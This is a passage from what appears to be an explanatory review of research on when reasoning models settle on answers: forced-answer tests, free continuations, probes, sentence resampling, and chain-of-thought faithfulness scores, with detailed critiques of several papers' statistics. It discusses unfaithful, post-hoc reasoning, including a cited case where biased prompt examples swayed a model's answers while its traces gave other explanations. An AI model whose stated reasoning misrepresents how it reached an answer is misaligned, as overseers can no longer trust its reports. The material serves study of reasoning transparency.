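The later answer was not always better. Shen and Yao's percentages imply that only the intermediate answer was right on 18 MuSR questions, and only the final answer was right on 16. On MMLU-Pro, the counts were 15 and 26. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the pattern in competition mathematics, where changes after a repeated answer were mostly corrections, doesn't hold everywhere.

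### Initial errors that survive full reasoning

A persistent answer can also be a persistent error. Shen and Yao asked two models for a direct answer without reasoning and then, in a separate run, for an answer with full reasoning. They counted how many of the initial wrong answers came back unchanged:

| Model | Questions | Direct answers that were wrong (%) | Wrong direct answers repeated after reasoning (%) |
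|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MMLU-Pro | 52.3 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | MuSR | 42.0 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | DetectBench (finding implicit evidence in a text) | 43.5 | 35.5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | MMLU-Pro | 41.4 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | MuSR | 37.5 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | DetectBench | 39.1 | 34.9 |

On MuSR, most wrong initial answers persisted. On the other two sets, roughly two-thirds or more changed, though not always to the right answer. The larger model was not consistently more likely to change a wrong initial answer. In the forecasting experiment by Sarfati and colleagues, the share of wrong forced answers that reappeared after reasoning was even larger than on MuSR.

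Shen and Yao describe this as an initial preference that persists through the reasoning. Their experiment supports a weaker claim, because they observed only the answers at the start and end. The model could have abandoned the wrong answer partway through and returned to it, or made the same mistake twice independently. Two wrong answers are also more likely to match when a question has few options. Forcing answers at several points in the same trace would show whether the error was there throughout, though a model could still make the same mistake independently at each point.

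The share of errors that persist also depends on whether it is calculated from the initial or the final errors. The percentages for Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Pro are consistent with a set of 350 questions in which the model gave 183 wrong direct answers and repeated 48 of them after reasoning. In the paper's main results, the model got 100 of 350 questions wrong with full reasoning. Assuming that both sets of figures describe the same runs, an estimated 26% of wrong direct answers survived reasoning, and 48% of the final errors were already present in the direct answers.

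### Looking only at wrong final answers

In *The Image Still Has a Say*, Pan, Xu and Shen (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B multiple-choice questions about images, let it finish its reasoning, and kept only the questions it answered wrongly. They then scored the options after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of each trace. They counted the model as committed from the first checkpoint where the wrong option it eventually chose ranked first and stayed first at every later checkpoint. On average across five sets of questions, the model had committed by the midpoint of the trace in 33.8% of the errors.

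About a third of the wrong final answers were in place by the midpoint, and about two-thirds settled later. These figures do not give the probability that a wrong option leading at the midpoint will remain the model's final answer, because Pan and colleagues excluded every trace in which the model recovered and answered correctly.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 400 wrong, and in 135 of those errors (33.8%) it had committed to the wrong answer by the midpoint. If a wrong option led at the midpoint of only 15 other traces and the model later dropped it, the wrong midpoint answer persisted in 135 of 150 traces, or 90%. If there were 405 such traces instead of 15, it persisted in 135 of 540, or 25%. Pan and colleagues' calculation would give 33.8% in both cases.

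The same selection affects Pan and colleagues' conclusion that the model settles on the wrong option after the first quarter of its reasoning. Before any reasoning, the correct option had a slightly higher average score than the wrong one, 0.285 to 0.268. After a quarter of the trace, the wrong option led by 0.285 to 0.266, and it stayed ahead. But every trace in the sample ended with the wrong option in first place, so its average score had to overtake the correct option's at some point. The wrong option's average can also move ahead early even if many individual traces settle much later, as the 33.8% figure implies.

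To estimate how often early errors persist, an experimenter would have to take every trace in which a wrong option leads at the midpoint, whatever the final answer, and count how many keep that option in the lead at every later checkpoint. Doing the same for traces in which the correct option leads at the midpoint would show whether wrong answers persist more often than correct ones.

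## Does a wrong forced answer mean the model has not found the answer yet?

A wrong forced answer doesn't necessarily mean the model has not found the answer yet. In Dalton's addition experiments, models that could give the right sum before any reasoning often gave a wrong one when forced to answer partway through the trace. A forced answer can be wrong because the cue interrupts a calculation, or because the model hasn't worked out the answer. The test alone can't distinguish these cases, so researchers have compared forced answers with free continuation and activation probes.

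### What each method measures

In *free continuation*, the experimenter leaves the reasoning section open and lets the model continue until it answers on its own. Continuations vary, so the experimenter usually samples several and counts how many reach the reference answer.

Suppose a question asks for 17 × 24, with 340 and 408 among the options, and the prefix ends after "17 × 20 = 340". A forced answer might be 340, the only product in the text. A free continuation can add 17 × 4 = 68 and reach 408. A probe might also predict 408 from the activations. These results don't contradict each other, because the methods measure different things:

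| Method | What happens after the prefix | What a correct result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | The model answers at once | The model can state the answer in response to this cue |
| Free continuation | The model reasons further, then answers | The model can reach the answer from this prefix with more reasoning |
| Activation probe | A classifier reads the model's activations | The activations contain information that predicts the answer |

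A failure is harder to interpret than a success, whichever method is used. The cue may have confused the model, a continuation may have run out of tokens, or the classifier may be too simple to find information that is there.

### The gap between forced answers and continuations

Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection—Extraction Gap*, generated both forced answers and free continuations from the same prefixes. They cut each trace at 10% intervals from 10% to 90% and sampled eight continuations per cut. For the thinking models, a problem met their threshold if at least six of the eight continuations were correct. To force an answer, they added a sentence beginning "Therefore, the final answer is" and the opening of an answer box, then decoded greedily for up to 64 tokens. Their formula adds this cue directly to the prefix, without an end-of-thinking marker, so it reads like the next line of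 the model's reasoning.

For Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, 70% of the 500 MATH-500 problems met the free-continuation threshold at 10% of the trace, but the forced answer at that point was correct for only 34%. Wang and Zhu call this difference the detection–extraction gap. They conclude that the model already has the answer but can't produce it when forced.

The paper gives several figures for the same model, question set and cut:

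| Free-continuation figure (%) | What it counts | Lead over the 34% for forced answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | Problems with at least six of eight continuations correct | 36 |
| 75 | Probably the average share of correct continuations over all problems | 41 |
| 82 | How often free continuation "recovers the correct answer", with no further definition | 48 |
| 89.0 | Average share of correct continuations on "solvable" problems, which at least one of four full runs solved | 55 |

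The paper also reports a gap of 54 points, probably calculated on the solvable problems. This gap can be compared with one from another experiment only if both use the same definition.

Wang and Zhu write in their abstract that forced answers fail on 42% of the problems that free continuation can solve, but this percentage seems to have the wrong denominator. They counted 208 problems that met the threshold but gave a wrong forced answer, and 208 is 42% of all 500 problems. If 350 problems (70%) met the threshold, forced answers failed on 59% of them. Forced answers were correct on the other 142 and on about 28 problems that missed the threshold, which together make up 34% of all 500.

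Whether a single problem meets the threshold also depends partly on luck. If each continuation has a 60% chance of being right, at least six of eight will be right 32% of the time. According to the paper, the measured share lies within 25 points of the true one with at least 91% probability, but the inequality it cites, 1 − 2*e*^(−2*N*ε²) with *N* = 8 and ε = 0.25, guarantees only 26%. Averages over hundreds of problems are much more reliable than the result for any one problem.

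### The total-variation bound

Wang and Zhu relate the gap to *total-variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Let P_free be the distribution of answers from free continuation, P_forced the distribution of forced answers, and *a*\* the correct answer. Then

P_free(*a*\*) − P_forced(*a*\*) ≤ d_TV(P_free, P_forced).

The gap is a lower limit on the distance between the two distributions, because the distance is the largest difference in probability for any event, and "the answer is *a*\*" is one such event. Suppose free continuation gives −50, 50 and 0 with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and forcing gives them with probabilities of 20%, 20% and 60%. If −50 is correct, the gap is 40 points. The event "the answer is −50 or 50" has a probability of 90% under free continuation and 40% under forcing. This is the largest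 difference for any event, so the distance is 50 points.

One of the paper's examples asks for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100. The terms form 50 pairs, each adding up to −1, so the sum is −50. At 10% of the trace, all eight free continuations gave −50, but the forced answer was 50. The measured gap is 1 − 0 = 1, the largest possible, which would mean the distributions of free and forced answers had no answer in common.

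The evidence for such an extreme difference is weak, because a model with a 69% chance of success would get eight out of eight about 5% of the time. Greedy decoding can also exaggerate the gap. If the model gave 50 a 51% probability and −50 a 49% probability in both contexts, the forced answer would always be 50, and the measured gap would be about 0.49 even though the cue had no effect.

At 10% of the trace, the model may have counted the 50 pairs without working out their sign. But the forced answer was still 50 at 80% of the trace, when this explanation is less plausible. This makes the example better evidence that a cue can cause an error than the 10% result would be alone.

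In another example, *f*(*x*) = 2^*x* and the task is to find the square root of *f*(*f*(*f*(*f*(1)))). Applying *f* four times gives 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, so the answer is 256. All eight continuations were correct, but the forced answer was 4. The paper describes 4 as the result of the first step, but it is the result of the second. If the model had reached 4 when it was forced to answer, it had not necessarily found 256.

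The bound holds for any two distributions, so it doesn't explain why these two differ. Wang and Zhu say it predicts that the gap will shrink as the prefix grows, and the gap did shrink, from 54 points at 10% to about 5 points at 70%. But it would also shrink if the model hadn't found the answer at 10% and had by 70%.

They also tried five cues on 100 problems and ranked them by how unusual each would be for the model. The average gap over three models followed this ranking exactly, but the order differed within individual models. For Qwen3-8B without thinking, the third-ranked cue had the smallest gap. All five cues left a large gap, so no single phrase explains the gap. The wording still mattered a lot, as in the tests by Mo and colleagues. Qwen3-32B's forced answers were right on 5% to 41% of the problems, depending on the cue.

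### Whether the model already had the answer

According to Wang and Zhu's abstract, 52% to 88% of the tokens in a trace come after the answer is "already determined". They count from the first cut at which enough continuations are correct. This shows only that the model can solve the problem from that point. The answer may not be determined yet, because each continuation may contain all the reasoning needed to find it.

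The continuations were about as long as the reasoning they replaced. On 100 MATH-500 problems, those from the 10% cut averaged 2,276 tokens, while the original traces had 2,163 tokens left. Wang and Zhu's early-stopping method ends the original trace once enough continuations are correct and returns their most common answer. Because the continuations run in parallel, the user may wait less, but the method generates 3.1 to 5.0 times as many tokens as a single full trace.

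If the first 10% of the trace had settled the answer, continuations from that point should succeed more often than attempts from scratch, but they did so only slightly more often. On the solvable problems, Qwen3-32B was right 87.6% of the time with no prefix and 89.0% from the 10% prefix. In another test on 50 problems, the success rate was already 90.1% at 2% of the trace, or about 60 tokens. If a high success rate were enough to show that an answer was determined, most of these answers would count as determined before the model had written anything.

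The paper also gives a much lower no-prefix baseline of 71.8%, for a majority vote over eight complete traces. This baseline would make the prefix look far more useful, but a vote over eight traces is unlikely to be ten points worse than one trace, which was right 82% of the time. The denominator may explain the difference, since 71.8% of 500 problems is 359, which is 87.6% of the 410 problems that a single run solved. The paper doesn't confirm this.

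Wang and Zhu also replaced 30% of the tokens in the prefix with random ones. At the 10% cut, success fell only from 97.5% to 94.8%, which they take as evidence that the answer is deeply embedded in the model's state. But a model that can solve the problem from the question alone would also do well with a damaged prefix.

The growth of forced accuracy fits this simpler explanation. On the same 50 problems used for the 2% cut, forced accuracy rose from 32.4% at 2% of the trace to 91.2% halfway through, while free continuation went from 90.1% to 88.2%. We would expect this pattern if the model usually worked out the answer in the first half of the trace and was very likely from the start to do so. The cue may still have failed to draw out some answers the model already had, as the sign error suggests, but the gap between forced and free accuracy doesn't show how many.

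The gain over the no-prefix baseline is a better measure of what the prefix contributes. Giving Qwen3-32B half the trace as a prefix raised its success on solvable MATH-500 problems by 6.4 points. On GPQA Diamond, the same prefix length gave gains of 4.7 to 8.8 points, depending on the model. Even this gain doesn't show that the model had settled on an answer, because a prefix can also help by setting up a good method.

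### Falling scores near the end

On MATH-500, the success rate of Qwen3-32B's free continuations fell from 81.0% when the trace was cut halfway to 67.5% when it was cut at 90%. For GPT-OSS 120B, it fell from 91.0% to 79.3%. Wang and Zhu suggest that later reasoning can disturb an answer the model could already reach.

A token limit may account for some of the decline. Each continuation could use at most twice the number of tokens left in the original trace. Qwen3-32B's traces averaged 2,878 tokens, so a typical continuation could use about 5,180 tokens at the 10% cut but only 576 at the 90% cut. If the model started checking its work late in the trace, it could run out of tokens before answering, which would count as a failure.

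On GPQA Diamond, where longer traces left more room, success rose towards the end. This fits the token-limit explanation, but GPQA Diamond also has a different answer format. Wang and Zhu don't report how many continuations reached the limit, so the decline is weak evidence that the later reasoning did harm. Giving every cut the same generous limit would show whether the token limit caused the decline.

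### Puzzles with more than one correct answer

If a problem has only one correct answer, two successful continuations must agree, even if each finds the answer independently. A problem with several correct answers allows a stronger test, because a model that solves it again can reach a different solution.

Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, used puzzles that assign five entities to five values under rules such as "E1 is not in V2". The puzzles in this test had exactly four or six valid solutions. For each of 24 puzzles per model, they took one complete response, cut its reasoning at every tenth from 10% to 90%, and sampled 16 continuations from each cut. They defined *commitment* as the share of continuations that ended on the same solution as the original response. The table shows where the median commitment first reached 90%:

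| Model | Four solutions (% of reasoning) | Six solutions (% of reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40 | 70 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct | 50 | 70 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 80 | 80 |

The model therefore committed to a solution gradually, over much of its reasoning. If it had chosen one at the start and kept to it, nearly all continuations from the 10% cut should have reached the same solution.

The no-prefix baseline is high here too, because models produce some solutions more often than others. On puzzles with six solutions, the most common one made up 58% to 72% of valid responses, depending on the model. Hou and Tang's diversity scores imply, by a rough calculation, that two independent responses to the same puzzle would agree about 40% to 50% of the time. An early commitment of 50% might therefore reflect only the model's usual preference, but 90% is well above what that preference would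 produce.

Hou and Tang also closed the reasoning section and made the models complete the answer line immediately. The share of valid answers fell by 57 to 86 percentage points. This drop is at least as large as Wang and Zhu's gap for Qwen3-32B, yet the continuations indicate that the models often hadn't chosen a solution early. A large gap between forced answers and full reasoning can therefore occur without the model already having a hidden answer. The comparison isn't exact, because Hou and Tang's forced answers were limited to 48 tokens and had to contain a complete assignment.

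The commitment analysis was exploratory and used small logic puzzles, so it doesn't show when models settle on answers to mathematics or science questions. Another limitation is that one of the three models, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, is an ordinary instruction-tuned model. The analysis does show that being able to solve a problem from a prefix is different from having settled on one answer.

### Resampling individual sentences

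Hou and Tang also found that commitment rose around the first trial assignment in the reasoning, such as "Suppose E4 = V2". Between the last cut before this assignment and the first cut after it, commitment rose by 11 points for GPT-OSS 20B, 18 for Olmo and 44 for Qwen3-1.7B. Each interval covers about a tenth of the reasoning, so other sentences may have contributed to the rise.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, developed a way to measure how much a single sentence affects the final answer. They cut a trace just before the sentence and let the model write a replacement and continue to a final answer, 100 times. They then compared these answers with those from continuations that kept the original sentence. Some replacements mean nearly the same thing as the original, so the main comparison uses only those with a different meaning. The more the two distributions of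 final answers differ, the more important the sentence is.

This *resampling* differs from forcing an answer because the model can carry out what the sentence proposes. Suppose a trace has reached a wrong result, and the next sentence is "Let me check this another way". The sentence contains no new result, so forcing an answer just before or after it would probably give the same wrong value. But if 80% of continuations end correctly when the sentence is kept, and only 40% do when it is replaced, the sentence had a large effect on the outcome.

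The methods can also disagree the other way. A sentence that states the product of two numbers may change the forced answer immediately, because the model can copy the product. But resampling will give that sentence little importance if the model would have calculated the product in the next sentence anyway. In the traces Bogdan and colleagues analysed, sentences that made plans or reconsidered earlier steps tended to have more influence than those that carried out calculations.

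An unchanged forced answer therefore doesn't show that a sentence was unimportant. Resampling can also miss a sentence's importance. It measures how much the sentence changes the ways the model might continue, so a sentence containing a necessary idea may still score low if the model would have stated that idea later anyway.

### Information in the text and the ability of the model

Whether a continuation is correct depends on both the prefix and the model that continues it. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated these influences in *Reasoning that Travels* by giving one model's prefixes to other models. Three stronger models wrote the traces, and four weaker ones answered from increasingly long prefixes, starting with an empty one. At each prefix length, the weaker models either had to answer immediately or could continue reasoning. They had access to the text of the prefix but not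 to the activations of the model that wrote it.

When given the complete trace, the weaker models differed from the stronger models in accuracy by an average of only 0.17 percentage points on AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, although they solved just 16% to 46% of the problems by themselves. A model may therefore give a correct forced answer at the end of a trace mainly because the text contains the answer, even if the model could not have solved the problem itself.

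Forced answers and answers given after further reasoning differed sharply before the end of the trace. Cheng and colleagues examined cases in which the stronger model was right and the weaker model was right after at least one prefix. On AIME, 94.5% of the first correct forced answers came at or after the prefix in which the correct number first appeared, but when the weaker models could continue reasoning, 88.1% of the first correct answers came before that point. A change from a wrong forced answer to a right one on AIME may therefore mean only that the number has now appeared in the text.

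Neither percentage measures copying or reasoning alone. The search for the correct number could pick up an intermediate value that equals the answer, which would place the answer's first appearance too early and inflate the 94.5%. The 88.1% includes problems that the weaker model could solve without help.

To find out how the text helped, Cheng and colleagues examined 494 AIME prefixes in which the correct answer had not yet appeared and the weaker model had failed without a prefix. Another language model classified 235 of them as mainly suggesting an approach, 234 as containing intermediate results, and 25 as mixed or unclear. A manual check agreed with 42 of 50 labels, so the even split is approximate. In both main groups, the text could make an answer easier to reach before that answer appeared in it.

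The balance differed on other tasks, such as MMLU-Pro, where 64.4% of the first correct forced answers came before the text stated the answer. The models' accuracies already differed when they saw none of the trace, and their ranking stayed fairly stable through much of it. These early answers therefore reflected the answering model's own knowledge as well as the text.

ZebraLogic, a set of logic grid puzzles, requires a whole table of values instead of one answer. When forced to answer, the weaker models first gave a correct table after an average of 82.8% of its entries had appeared in the text. When allowed to continue freely, they first succeeded after 37.7% had appeared. The prefix often contained enough clues for the model to complete the puzzle, but not enough for it to write down the whole solution immediately.

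These results also make a successful continuation weaker evidence that the model had already found the answer without stating it. If a different model can continue a trace to the right answer, the prefix is useful, but the model that wrote it may not have known the answer at the time.

### Answers that a probe can predict before reasoning

A probe avoids the cue because it needs no output from the model. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* trained its probes on activations at the last token before the model began to reason. It used five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families and four sets of yes-or-no questions. For each model and task, the researchers averaged the activations for questions the model eventually answered "yes" and subtracted the average for those it answered "no", which gave them a direction. The more closely a new question's activations pointed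 in this direction, the more likely the model should be to answer "yes".

They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen "yes" question above a randomly chosen "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On questions about anachronisms, social behaviour and sports, the probes scored between 0.81 and 1.00. On logical deduction, where written reasoning usually helped most, they scored only between 0.69 and 0.88.

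The researchers tested whether the direction affected the answer by adding it to the activations while the model wrote, a technique called *steering*. In one example, steering towards "yes" made a model write that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and then accept a false statement about him. Steering in the probe's direction changed more answers than steering equally far in unrelated directions, so the direction seems to represent something relevant to the answer.

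This doesn't establish that the model had chosen its answer before reasoning. The researchers steered every token after the prompt, including the answer, so they may have pushed the model towards "yes" at the end instead of changing an earlier decision. They acknowledge this ambiguity. Stopping the steering before the model states its answer would help resolve it.

A probe can also predict an answer from information that is not itself an answer. The researchers looked up the words most closely associated with the directions and tended to find general concepts such as "impossible". If a sentence about an iPhone at Iwo Jima activates that concept, an observer can guess that the model will call the sentence anachronistic. The model may still have to apply the concept to the question, and its reasoning may lead to a different answer.

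Later reasoning can override an answer that a probe predicts very well. On anachronisms, where the probe's AUC was at least 0.988 for every model, removing the reasoning changed only 2% to 14% of the answers, so the models usually had enough information to answer without it. But replacing the reasoning with a version containing a misleading error changed 52% to 78% of the answers.

Steering rarely changed GPT-OSS 20B's answers, even on anachronisms, where its probe scored above 0.9. The information was present in the activations, but there is no sign that the model used it in that form. The probes in *Reasoning Theater*, which predicted many final answers early in the trace, also call for caution, because good prediction alone doesn't show what the model would say if it had to stop.

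On sports questions, a probe of Gemma 2 9B scored 0.956 before the model did any reasoning. But when the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with an ellipsis on 50 questions it had answered correctly, 52% of the answers changed. In a separate test with a prompt designed for direct answers, the model got 77.8% of all the sports questions right, compared with 89.0% with reasoning. Even if every error in the direct test fell on a question the model could answer with reasoning, it would have missed only about 25% of those questions. Much of the 52% therefore probably came from the unfamiliar format rather than from the model not having found the answer.

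## What does an early match show about faithfulness?

An early match shows that a model could give its eventual answer before its reasoning was complete. Concluding that the trace is unfaithful requires three further assumptions, none of which the match establishes: that the answer could no longer change, that the later reasoning had no effect on it, and that reasoning without an effect gives a false account of how the model reached its answer.

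Lanham and colleagues argued that there is no strong reason to expect post-hoc reasoning to be faithful. But they warned that it can still be faithful, and that reasoning that isn't post-hoc can be unfaithful. A high match rate is therefore a reason to suspect unfaithfulness, but it doesn't measure it.

### From an available answer to an unfaithful trace

An early match doesn't show that the answer was settled, since the models in Dalton's addition experiments lost a correct answer and later recovered it.

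Even an answer that persists at every cut may depend on the later text when the model runs uninterrupted. Someone who can work out 12 × 15 in her head may still do it on paper and copy the result. She didn't need the paper, but a slip on it would have changed her answer. The two tests of post-hoc reasoning by Lanham and colleagues suggest that models sometimes do the same. On all eight tasks, the area over the match curve was larger when they inserted a mistake into the trace than when they cut it short (0.15 versus 0.07 on OpenBookQA, and 0.07 versus 0.02 on ARC Easy). On some questions, the model could probably do without the later text but still followed an error in it. Part of the difference may be noise, because the model wrote a new continuation after each mistake, and a new continuation can end differently for reasons unrelated to the mistake.

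Written reasoning that had no effect on the answer can still accurately describe how the model reached it. For example, a model might work out an answer internally and then write down the same steps. A forced-answer test can't distinguish this accurate post-hoc trace from an invented justification, because both could produce the same forced answers.

A late match doesn't prove faithfulness either, because the reasoning may affect the answer in ways that its words don't reveal. To test whether the model was using the extra tokens for computation it didn't write down, Lanham and colleagues replaced the trace with dots, and accuracy did not improve over answering without reasoning. To test whether the exact wording carried hidden information, they had another model paraphrase the trace, and accuracy stayed about the same. These results are evidence against both possibilities, but only for their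 2023 model. A trace can also leave out an influence. In an experiment by Turpin and colleagues, biased examples in the prompt swayed a model's answers, but the model gave other explanations in its traces.

### Three senses of faithfulness

*Drop the Act* separates three questions that researchers group under "faithfulness". *Temporal faithfulness* is about whether the model keeps writing after its answer is available. *Causal faithfulness* is about whether the written steps caused the answer, and *logical faithfulness*, or logical support, is about whether the steps entail it.

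Suppose a model is asked for the smallest prime factor of 391. It rules out every prime up to 13, notes that 17 × 23 = 391, and answers 17, but it also answers 17 when forced to stop after the first sentence. The trace lacks temporal faithfulness, because most of it comes after the answer was available, but it has full logical support. Its causal faithfulness is unknown, since the model may have taken the 17 from the written multiplication or from memory. If the model had instead argued that 391 must be divisible by 17 because it ends in 1, the trace would have no logical support, yet the forced answers could be the same.

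Forced-answer tests directly measure only the temporal property, which is the furthest of the three from Jacovi and Goldberg's definition. Text written after the answer is available may waste tokens, but it isn't misleading unless it presents the question as still open.

The measurement also depends on when an answer counts as available. *Drop the Act* uses the commitment point *c*, the first step after which the forced answer is correct. For a trace of *T* steps, the share of reasoning it counts as redundant is

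(*T* − *c*) / max(*T* − 1, 1).

The score does not require the answer to persist after *c*. Suppose the forced answers after steps 1 to 6 are C, C, B, C, C, C, and C is correct. Then *c* is 1 and the score is 5/5 = 1, the maximum, even though the model gave a wrong answer after step 3. Using the stable point, step 4, instead of *c* would give 2/5 = 0.4. A trace whose forced answers are never correct scores 0, but according to the paper, this does not make it faithful.

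Other researchers call a trace unfaithful when it lacks logical support. *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought* (2024) uses the word for traces in which incorrect steps lead to a right answer or correct steps lead to a wrong one. It finds more of these traces in logical reasoning tasks than in others. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) covers two kinds of failure. In implicit post-hoc rationalization, a model's answers show a systematic bias that goes unmentioned in its traces. In unfaithful illogical shortcuts, the model simplifies a problem with clearly illogical steps.

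If a model's reasoning doesn't logically support its answer, that is some evidence that the reasoning didn't produce the answer. When incorrect steps lead to a right answer, for example, the model may well have found the answer another way, although two errors can also cancel out. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites two experiments in which answers often stayed the same after researchers disrupted the logic of the reasoning. Logical support is much weaker evidence that the reasoning did produce the answer, because a model can also write a valid argument for an answer it already has.

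### A check that leaves the answer unchanged

Suppose the model in the 391 example writes 17 × 23 early and then checks it by adding 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 3 = 51 to get 391. The forced answer is 17 before and after the check, so a score based on early matches counts the check as redundant. But checks are useful because they can catch mistakes, even though a successful check leaves the answer unchanged. If the sum had come to 381, the model might have gone back and found its mistake.

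*Drop the Act* includes a real case from a programming task. The program had to find the largest difference between the count of a character that appears an odd number of times and the count of one that appears an even number of times. The model kept rechecking whether the result could be negative, although it had already settled this. Its trace ran to 9,883 characters, and the program passed all ten tests. The paper's probe, trained on forced-answer labels, gave the trace a score of 0.995 for redundant reasoning. That score seems fair, since repeating the same check adds little. But the forced answers would be as constant during the first check as during the fifth, so we can't tell from them which checks were worthwhile.

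Testing whether later reasoning would catch a mistake requires introducing one. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) did this with six models in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* ("thinking drafts" are reasoning traces). They inserted a step that restated the answer options incorrectly, either by moving each option to a different letter or by adding an error to the option the model had chosen. The model then continued its reasoning. It passed if it openly corrected the step and kept its conclusion, or if it accepted the step and changed its conclusion accordingly.

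Average pass rates on GPQA Diamond ranged from 45.5% to 58.1%, depending on the model. The inserted step had the intended effect more often when it read as a reconsideration of earlier work. For QwQ-32B and the shifted letters, the pass rate was 68.8% with this wording and 40.4% when the step looked like ordinary reasoning. Xiong and colleagues also found that explicit corrections were more effective at returning the model to its original conclusion when the error came near the end of the trace. An unchanged answer therefore counts as evidence that the reasoning works if the model has corrected an inserted error, but as evidence that the reasoning was unnecessary if the trace has been cut short.

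### A changed answer that comes from the cue

A change in the answer can also be unrelated to the reasoning. In one experiment, Garcia replaced the sentence that stated the answer with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." Phi-3-mini, a small model, then reversed the sign of its answer on 58 of 100 problems, and Qwen2.5-7B did so on 94 of 100. Their accuracy was 41% and 6%, so the reversed signs account for almost every error. When the replacement was instead the neutral sentence "The calculation above gives the result", accuracy rose to 90% for Phi-3-mini and 27% for Qwen2.5-7B.

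Suppose a model answers 42 from the question alone and −42 after a trace that ends with the first of these sentences. A score that treats every changed answer as evidence of reliance on the reasoning would rate this trace faithful, even though the steps support 42 and the added sentence produced the minus sign.

The added sentence also distorted another test. When Garcia introduced errors into the last third of each solution, accuracy rose from 41% to 53% for Phi-3-mini and from 6% to 16% for Qwen2.5-7B, apparently because the errors disrupted that sentence. A reader who saw only the accuracy figures could have concluded that the final steps of a correct solution lower accuracy.

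### When a faithfulness score measures ability

Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, applied such a score to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 to test whether sampling several traces and taking a majority vote makes the reasoning more faithful. Each model wrote 1, 5 or 20 traces for each of 100 GSM8K problems. In a separate request, it was told to give only the final number. A trace scored 1 for faithfulness if its answer differed from this number and 0 if it matched.

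The score depends heavily on how well the model does without reasoning. With a single trace per problem, DeepSeek answered 98 of the 100 problems correctly after reasoning and scored 0.44, which means its answers with and without reasoning matched on 56 problems. At most two of those matches could be wrong, so its accuracy without reasoning must have been between 54% and 58%. For a model that always answers correctly after reasoning, the score equals its error rate without reasoning. If a new version of DeepSeek wrote the same traces but could solve 90 of the problems without reasoning, its score would fall to about 0.10.

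Mehta reports that Claude's score rose from 0.270 with one trace to 0.891 with five, then fell to 0.661 with twenty, and suggests that Claude overthinks when it has to produce several traces. But the score is an average over individual traces, and in this kind of sampling the model generates each trace without access to the others, so the expected score should be the same however many traces it writes.

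Something else probably changed between the runs. If the program that read the answers found no recognized format, it took the last number in the response, and a misread answer usually counts as faithful. Claude's reported accuracy of 74.3% with five traces is impossible on exactly 100 problems, so some responses may have been missing. The intervals for single traces also look too narrow. GPT-5.2's score of 0.540 has a reported 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.58, but 100 yes-or-no scores would give roughly 0.44 to 0.64.

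Chance agreement also distorts the score. A model that guesses at random when it answers without reasoning will match its later answer about a quarter of the time on four-option questions, but hardly ever on open-ended ones. It therefore scores about 0.75 in the first format and nearly 1 in the second, even though it is guessing in both cases. A weak model that picks option A both times scores 0, which makes its reasoning look completely unfaithful.

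Bentham and colleagues raised both problems in 2024, but Mehta neither cites them nor corrects for accuracy. To correct for letter preferences, Bentham and colleagues divide the agreement rate by how often a model repeats its letter after the options are shuffled. A model that always picks A has an agreement rate of 100% and always repeats its letter, so its corrected value is 1. A model that always answers correctly also has an agreement rate of 100%, but shuffling four options usually moves the right answer. It therefore repeats its letter only 25% of the time, which gives it a corrected value of 4. The division itself may produce part of the close relationship they found between the corrected measure and accuracy.

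Bentham and colleagues' broader objection doesn't depend on this correction. A capable model may store in its parameters the information that a trace would spell out, and so give the same answer with or without the trace. They reject the idea that this automatically makes its reasoning less faithful than a weaker model's. They suggest finding the parameters that store the information in each step and altering them. If the trace is faithful, this should change the answer more than random alterations do.

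In the original paper, Lanham and colleagues found that models gave the same answer with and without reasoning more often when the models were larger and when addition problems were easier. They suggested that people who need faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model. If the measure mainly tracks ability, as the objection holds, following this advice could reduce accuracy without making the reasoning more faithful.

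More recent evidence supports the concern about accuracy. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared automatic measures with human judgments of whether individual traces were faithful. Predicting that a trace is unfaithful whenever its answer is wrong gave an AUC of 0.696. None of the measures designed to detect unfaithfulness did better, although a language model acting as a judge reached 0.782.

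The measures worked somewhat on correct answers, with AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.67. On incorrect answers, Angdembay and colleagues could not distinguish any measure from chance, even though 69% of the traces that people labeled unfaithful ended in incorrect answers.

The human labels and early-match scores tend to disagree about which answers come from unfaithful reasoning. People found unfaithful reasoning mostly behind wrong answers, while early matches are common on easy questions that the model gets right. The human labels aren't a neutral standard either, because a reader can see whether the steps support the answer but not what happened inside the model. The two methods may be measuring different senses of faithfulness.

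### Before and after a stated answer

Garcia showed how much a test can be distorted when a model copies a stated answer. He introduced errors into different parts of worked solutions that ended with an explicit answer. Errors in the last third reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from 97% to 21%, while errors in the first or middle third had almost no effect, so the model seemed to rely only on the last steps. But after he removed the sentence stating the answer, errors in the last third reduced accuracy only from 96% to 92%.

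Garcia then combined correct and incorrect steps with correct and incorrect final answers:

| Steps | Stated final answer | Qwen2.5-3B accuracy (%) | Qwen3-8B accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100 | 100 |
| Incorrect | Correct | 95 | 98.7 |
| Correct | Incorrect | 40 | 35.3 |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | 2 | 4.7 |

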